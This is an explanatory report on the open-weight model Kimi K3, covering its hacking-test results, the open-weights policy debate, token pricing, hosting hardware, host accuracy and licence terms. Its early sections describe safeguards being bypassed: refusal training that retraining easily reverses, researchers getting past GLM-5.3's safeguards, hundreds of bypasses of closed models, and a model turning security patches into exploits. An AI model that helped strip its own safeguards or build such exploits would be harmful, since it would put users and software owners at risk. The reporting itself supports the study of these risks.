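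GLM-5.3 also makes distillation less needed as an explanation. Its predecessor did worse than K3 on both institutes' tests, but by September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai thus closed much of the gap in about two months, when Claude's filters would have kept most hacking material out of its reach. Further training of an existing model can evidently supply the missing skills without a teacher model to demonstrate them.

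### K3's safeguards

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The institutes tested it before Moonshot released the weights, so this was Moonshot's original model rather than an altered copy.

The tests measured the most each model could do, with the American models' system-level safeguards switched off. Those safeguards are on in the public versions, so a malicious member of the public could use all of the capability behind K3's 32% score but much less of that behind the American models' 76%. For that person, the practical gap was smaller than the difference in scores, and K3 may even have been the more useful model.

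The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But a company that runs its own model can fix a weakness for every user at once.

### Why open-weight safeguards don't last

Some safeguards run on the company's computers, separately from the model. The company can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban customers. Opus 5's fallback to an older model is another safeguard of this kind. These safeguards aren't included when weights are downloaded, so they offer no protection once somebody runs the model elsewhere. A responsible host can add its own filters, but an attacker running the model has no reason to.

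Developers build other safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse harmful requests. AISI describes this refusal training as often easy to reverse, because anyone who has the weights can train them again.

A release is also permanent. People can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor their use. If Moonshot found a dangerous ability in K3, it could change its own service and publish a safer version, but the July files would keep working.

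A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous ability out. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before releasing the weights. This should be more durable than refusal training, because removing a model's refusals doesn't restore an ability it lacks. But K3.1 Pro was still capable enough to become the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's test networks, according to the institute's December result. Moonshot may have weakened skills that those tests don't measure, or the model may have been even stronger before the change.

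Z.ai also meant to strengthen GLM-5.3's safety controls while it held back the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues nevertheless got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude. They work for Claude's developer, which competes with Z.ai, but their result agrees with AISI's, which found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of other open-weight models.

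### The case for openness

The industry letter of 24 July, which Microsoft hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that restrictions are the wrong response. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, but not Anthropic.

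The letter argues that outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its faults and develop protections. Closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders may not detect. The tests of K3 support part of this. Irregular needed only the published files to test K3, whereas nobody can measure a closed model's full hacking ability unless its developer switches off the safeguards. AISI also notes that some safety research requires the weights.

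The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Hugging Face, the site that hosts K3's weights, used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI models attacked them in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, called that claim overstated.

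Restricted access to a closed model can help defenders too. The organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI likewise values the lag because it gives time to prepare. But somebody has to choose which defenders get access, and a small company or a foreign hospital may not be among them.

The letter's third argument is that if a few companies control all advanced AI, each becomes a single point of failure, and customers depend on their decisions. The owner of a copy of K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot does, while Fable 5's customers lost access while it was off the market. This benefit can't be separated from the risk, because both exist only because nobody can take the weights back.

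Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter within days in a statement published by Anthropic. He rejects a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where an attack might be quick to prepare but a defence would take years.

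Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that both sides have money at stake. OpenAI's signature shows that selling closed models doesn't determine a company's position.

The practical disagreement is about timing, since the letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants evidence from tests before release. A developer can release a closed model and act if signs of harm appear, but by then it would be too late to withhold an open-weight model. That is a good reason to test the most capable open-weight models before release. K3's results would have been a weak case for withholding it, given how far it trailed the closed models, but the case is stronger for GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro.

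Evidence of actual harm was still mixed in the autumn. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that, in an experiment, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. An attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and has long defended open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of the predicted disaster. A wave of critical software flaws that some called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for the expensive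 repairs ahead. The wave doesn't settle the matter, because defenders also find and disclose flaws, and attackers can also use closed models.

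## What Kimi K3 costs to run and what its licence allows

K3's token prices were 40% lower than Opus 5's, and in July it cost less than half as much per task on the index. It was still expensive for an open-weight model, slow on Moonshot's own service and too large for most organisations to run themselves. Its licence lets almost anyone use it for free, but larger companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

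### Token prices and cost per task

Services charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price for the tokens it writes (output), including its reasoning. Cached input costs much less because the service processed it in an earlier request and saved the result for reuse.

The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens, taken from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* and the July articles by Artificial Analysis. The last column gives the average cost per task on version 4.1 of the index, with each model at max effort.

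| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $0.94 |

All three of K3's token prices are 60% of Opus 5's. If K3 had used as many tokens of each type as Opus 5, it would have cost $1.22 per task. It cost $0.94, so it probably used fewer tokens. Anthropic also charges 25% extra to store new input in the cache, which may explain part of the difference. Sonnet 5 has the same token prices as K3 but cost 63% more per task.

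K3's price advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was much smaller, at ten cents per task, and Sol scored two points higher on the index. Opus 5 became cheaper at lower effort. Opus 4.8 scored one point less than K3 and cost $1.80 per task, and Opus 5 could beat it for less money at the high and xhigh settings.

Cost per task also depends on the index version. By September, K3 cost $2.00 per task on a later version, according to Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3 vs K2-V2*. Its token prices hadn't changed, but the tests had become harder.

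### The cost of one office task

AA-Briefcase, the private test of long office projects, shows where the money goes. Artificial Analysis reported that K3 cost an average of $10.57 per task there, over 83 turns, and wrote about 120,000 tokens. The cost of a task is:

cost = (new input × $3 + cached input × $0.30 + output × $15) / 1,000,000

The output cost $1.80 and the input cost the remaining $8.77. An agent's input is large because the software resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, including the files the agent has read.

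The article doesn't say how much of the input was cached, so the next table assumes 90%. In *Kimi K3 from day zero*, Umans AI, a small hosting company, reports measuring 89.7% on replayed agent traffic.

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1.54 million | $3.00 | $4.62 |
| Cached input | 13.85 million | $0.30 | $4.15 |
| Output | 0.12 million | $15.00 | $1.80 |
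| Total | 15.5 million | | $10.57 |

On this assumption, K3 read about 185,000 tokens per turn. Without caching, the same task would have cost about $48. The share of input that a service can cache therefore affects the cost of long agent work more than the output price does.

The number of turns also affects the cost. Fable 5 averaged 67 turns and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 50. K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on this test, even though Opus 4.8's token prices were two thirds higher.

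### Expensive for an open-weight model

K3 was more expensive to run than buyers had come to expect of open-weight models. By Artificial Analysis's figures for version 4.1 of the index, it cost about three times as much per task as GLM-5.2 ($0.32) and over 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro ($0.04). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives a higher figure for GLM-5.2, $0.47, which is still half of K3's cost.

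Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, cost $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. K3 used about a fifth fewer output tokens than K2.6 to complete the index (132 million against 166 million), but at list prices those tokens cost about $1,980, compared with $664 for K2.6.

K3's prices are also high for a large open-weight model. The median prices for that group are $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output, according to Artificial Analysis, so cheap open-weight models are still available. K3 showed that an open-weight model near the frontier could sell at the price of a mid-range proprietary one.

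### Speed

K3 took an average of 56.4 minutes per AA-Briefcase task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 and 3.8 times as long as Grok 4.5. It probably spent most of that time generating tokens. Moonshot's service produced around 40 tokens per second in the autumn, and at that rate 120,000 tokens take 50 minutes.

Other hosts were much faster. Artificial Analysis' October snapshot, *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, lists 38 tokens per second for Moonshot, 115 for Fireworks and 133 for Amazon Bedrock. At Fireworks' speed, the writing would take about 17 minutes. Two small hosts, Inco and LithosAI, had versions that ran at more than 400 tokens per second.

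Hosts can reach such speeds with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and K3 checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. K3 keeps only the tokens that pass, so the method shouldn't make its answers less accurate.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the technique raised a single user's speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second when vLLM, a free program for running language models, ran K3 on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. K3 accepted an average of 4.7 tokens per step in coding but only 2.6 in creative writing, where the next word is harder to guess. LMSYS (2026) reports similar speeds for SGLang, a competing program, which produced 113 tokens per second without the technique and 423 with it.

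K3 was therefore slow mostly because of Moonshot's service. Opus 5 customers who want more speed have fewer hosts to choose from.

### Memory and hardware

Anyone who wants to run K3 must first fit it into the memory of a group of AI chips. K3 stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers, and a byte has 8 bits:

2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The files on Hugging Face are larger, at 1.56 terabytes. The 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which raises the average to 4.25 bits. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* also shows that only the experts that the router chooses from use this format, and that the attention layers and other parts use 16 bits. The experts have about 2.72 trillion parameters and everything else has about 57 billion:

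2.72 trillion × 4.25 / 8 + 57 billion × 16 / 8 = 1.445 + 0.114 = 1.56 terabytes

At 16 bits throughout, K3 would need about 5.6 terabytes. The chips also need spare memory for the conversations in progress.

| Chips | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 8 | vLLM's minimum |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | vLLM's minimum |
| Nvidia H200 | 16 | a user's report |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 | Hyperstack's guide |
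| Any accelerators in one fast network | 64 or more | Moonshot's recommendation |

vLLM's developers write that K3 "can barely fit" in one server with eight B300 chips, and their installation guide recommends several servers for production traffic. According to Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips because K3 runs more efficiently when many of them share a fast connection.

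K3 can run on older chips, but it takes more effort. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running it on two servers with SGLang, after vLLM failed because of a memory bug.

### Renting chips or paying by the token

Few organisations would save money by running K3 themselves. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for the 32 H100 chips in its guide, or about $46,000 for 30 days. At Moonshot's prices, $46,000 buys about 20 billion tokens if 70% are cached input, 20% are new input and 10% are output. The same amount would pay for about 4,400 AA-Briefcase tasks.

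A test by Lambda, another company that rents out chips, shows how hard it is to match the hosted price. Lambda ran K3 on 16 B200 chips for 32 users at once, with four input tokens for every output token. The system wrote 298 tokens per second in total. An hour of this work would cost $29 on Moonshot's service:

1.07 million output tokens × $15 + 4.30 million input tokens × $3 = $29

That is $1.81 per chip. Hyperstack charges $2 an hour for an H100, which is older and less powerful than a B200. A customer who rented Lambda's set-up would therefore probably pay more than the hosted price, even if it were never idle. Each user also got only about nine tokens per second, and at that speed an AA-Briefcase task would take more than three and a half hours.

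Large installations process far more tokens per chip. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens per second per chip for a system that reads input and writes output on different machines. Lambda's system processed 93, including input. The tests used different set-ups, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a big host can clearly spread the cost of its chips over far more work. At small scale, one of Umans AI's early set-ups ran at a good speed only with two sessions on each pair of machines, which the company called "a lab result, not a product".

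Self-hosting K3 is therefore realistic mainly for cloud companies and for large companies, governments and research groups that already have suitable chips. It can also make sense for an organisation that can't send its data to an outside service or that needs to retrain the model. For everyone else, the practical benefit of open weights is being able to choose which company hosts the model.

### How accuracy varies between hosts

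In its August launch article for the Endpoint Accuracy Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) says that hosts of the same model differ in accuracy because some store parameters with less precision to save memory, write their own low-level code, cut off long answers or make mistakes.

The index uses three tests with equal weight: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 25 questions about long documents. Artificial Analysis repeats each test between three and 25 times. It also runs the official weights on its own chips, as a reference, and divides each host's score by the reference score:

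endpoint accuracy = (tool calling ratio + exam ratio + long-document ratio) / 3 × 100%

A host that matched the reference on two tests but scored only 85% of it on the third would get 95%.

The differences were large for some earlier models. The strictest limits on answer length cut GLM-5.2's exam score to at most half the reference score. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling with some hosts, compared with 37% for the reference.

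K3's hosts were more consistent. The November results in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* range from 95% to 101% across 11 services.

| Host | Accuracy relative to the reference | Seconds until the answer starts | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 101% | 28 | 0.0% |
| Parasail | 101% | 34 | 6.1% |
| Moonshot | 100% | 48 | 8.8% |
| Modal | 100% | 33 | 0.0% |
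| Nebius | 100% | 35 | 2.6% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 99% | 20 | 0.0% |
| Makora | 99% | 36 | 0.0% |
| Baseten | 98% | 18 | 0.0% |
| Fireworks | 97% | 18 | 0.0% |
| DigitalOcean | 97% | 40 | 0.0% |
| Databricks | 95% | 18 | 0.0% |

Differences of a point or two in accuracy may be due to chance. K3 may vary less between hosts than other models do because its weights already come in a 4-bit format, so hosts have less to gain from compressing them further. Databricks, which had the lowest accuracy, also accepts only 205,000 tokens at once instead of a million.

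K3's first index score came from Moonshot's own service. Moonshot's 100% suggests that the released weights are as good as the model tested there.

A weaker host could still lower K3's standing considerably. If all its results on version 4.1.1 of the index fell by 5%, its score would drop from 60 to 57, and its gap with Opus 5 would double from three points to six. This estimate is rough because the endpoint index doesn't test office work or long terminal tasks.

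### The Kimi K3 License

The licence Moonshot AI published with the weights gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model. It explicitly allows fine-tuning and derivative works. Users must keep the copyright notice and obey the law, and they get no warranty. The licence has no list of banned uses. Unlike Anthropic's terms for Claude, it doesn't forbid training competing models on K3's outputs.

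Two conditions apply to larger companies:

- A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months.
- A commercial product that uses K3 must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

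"Model as a Service" means giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Apps that build K3 into particular features don't count, nor do services that only pass requests to another host.

The $20 million in the first condition covers all of the group's revenue, not just sales of model access. A company that meets this condition needs an agreement for any commercial use of K3, even in a product unrelated to hosting.

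Neither condition applies to customers who use K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners, or to internal use, which the licence defines narrowly. The internal-use exception would cover a cloud company that used K3 to summarise its own meetings, but not one that sent K3's reports to clients, because that would make the model's outputs available to third parties.

K2 had a simpler licence. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) added only the display condition, with the same thresholds, to the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot no longer calls the K3 licence "modified MIT" and credits the company for describing the model as "open weight" rather than "open source".

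That description is accurate. The Open Source Definition, the usual standard for such licences, forbids discrimination against groups of users or kinds of business. Some people had already called K2's display condition incompatible with the definition when Stef asked a mailing list on open-source licensing about it in 2025, in *A new kind of badgeware license?* K3's hosting condition is a clearer breach, because it singles out one kind of business above a certain revenue.

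Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Moonshot can therefore ask most hosts for a share of their revenue, which it couldn't do with K2. This may be one reason most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, charged the same as Moonshot on the day it released the weights. By October some were cheaper. For the token mix from the rental comparison, Makora charged $1.72 per million tokens and Moonshot $2.31.

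The agreements also create a political risk. Large American hosts could use K2 without a contract with Moonshot, but they need one for K3, so US sanctions on Moonshot would affect them more directly.

### Adoption

Cloud companies took up K3 quickly. By October, 13 companies offered it, including Amazon and Databricks, and some sold several versions at different speeds. Eleven still offered it in November, after the launch of K3.1 Pro.

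Outside engineers also improved the software for running K3. Moonshot published its code for Kimi Delta Attention, and an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on H100 chips. vLLM's developers tested the changes on newer chips within a day and then added them to vLLM.

The number of hosts shows that companies expected demand for K3, but it doesn't measure how many people used it. Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July, which suggests that early demand was strong, at least relative to its computing power. Artificial Analysis now marks K3 as deprecated and recommends K3.1 Pro instead.
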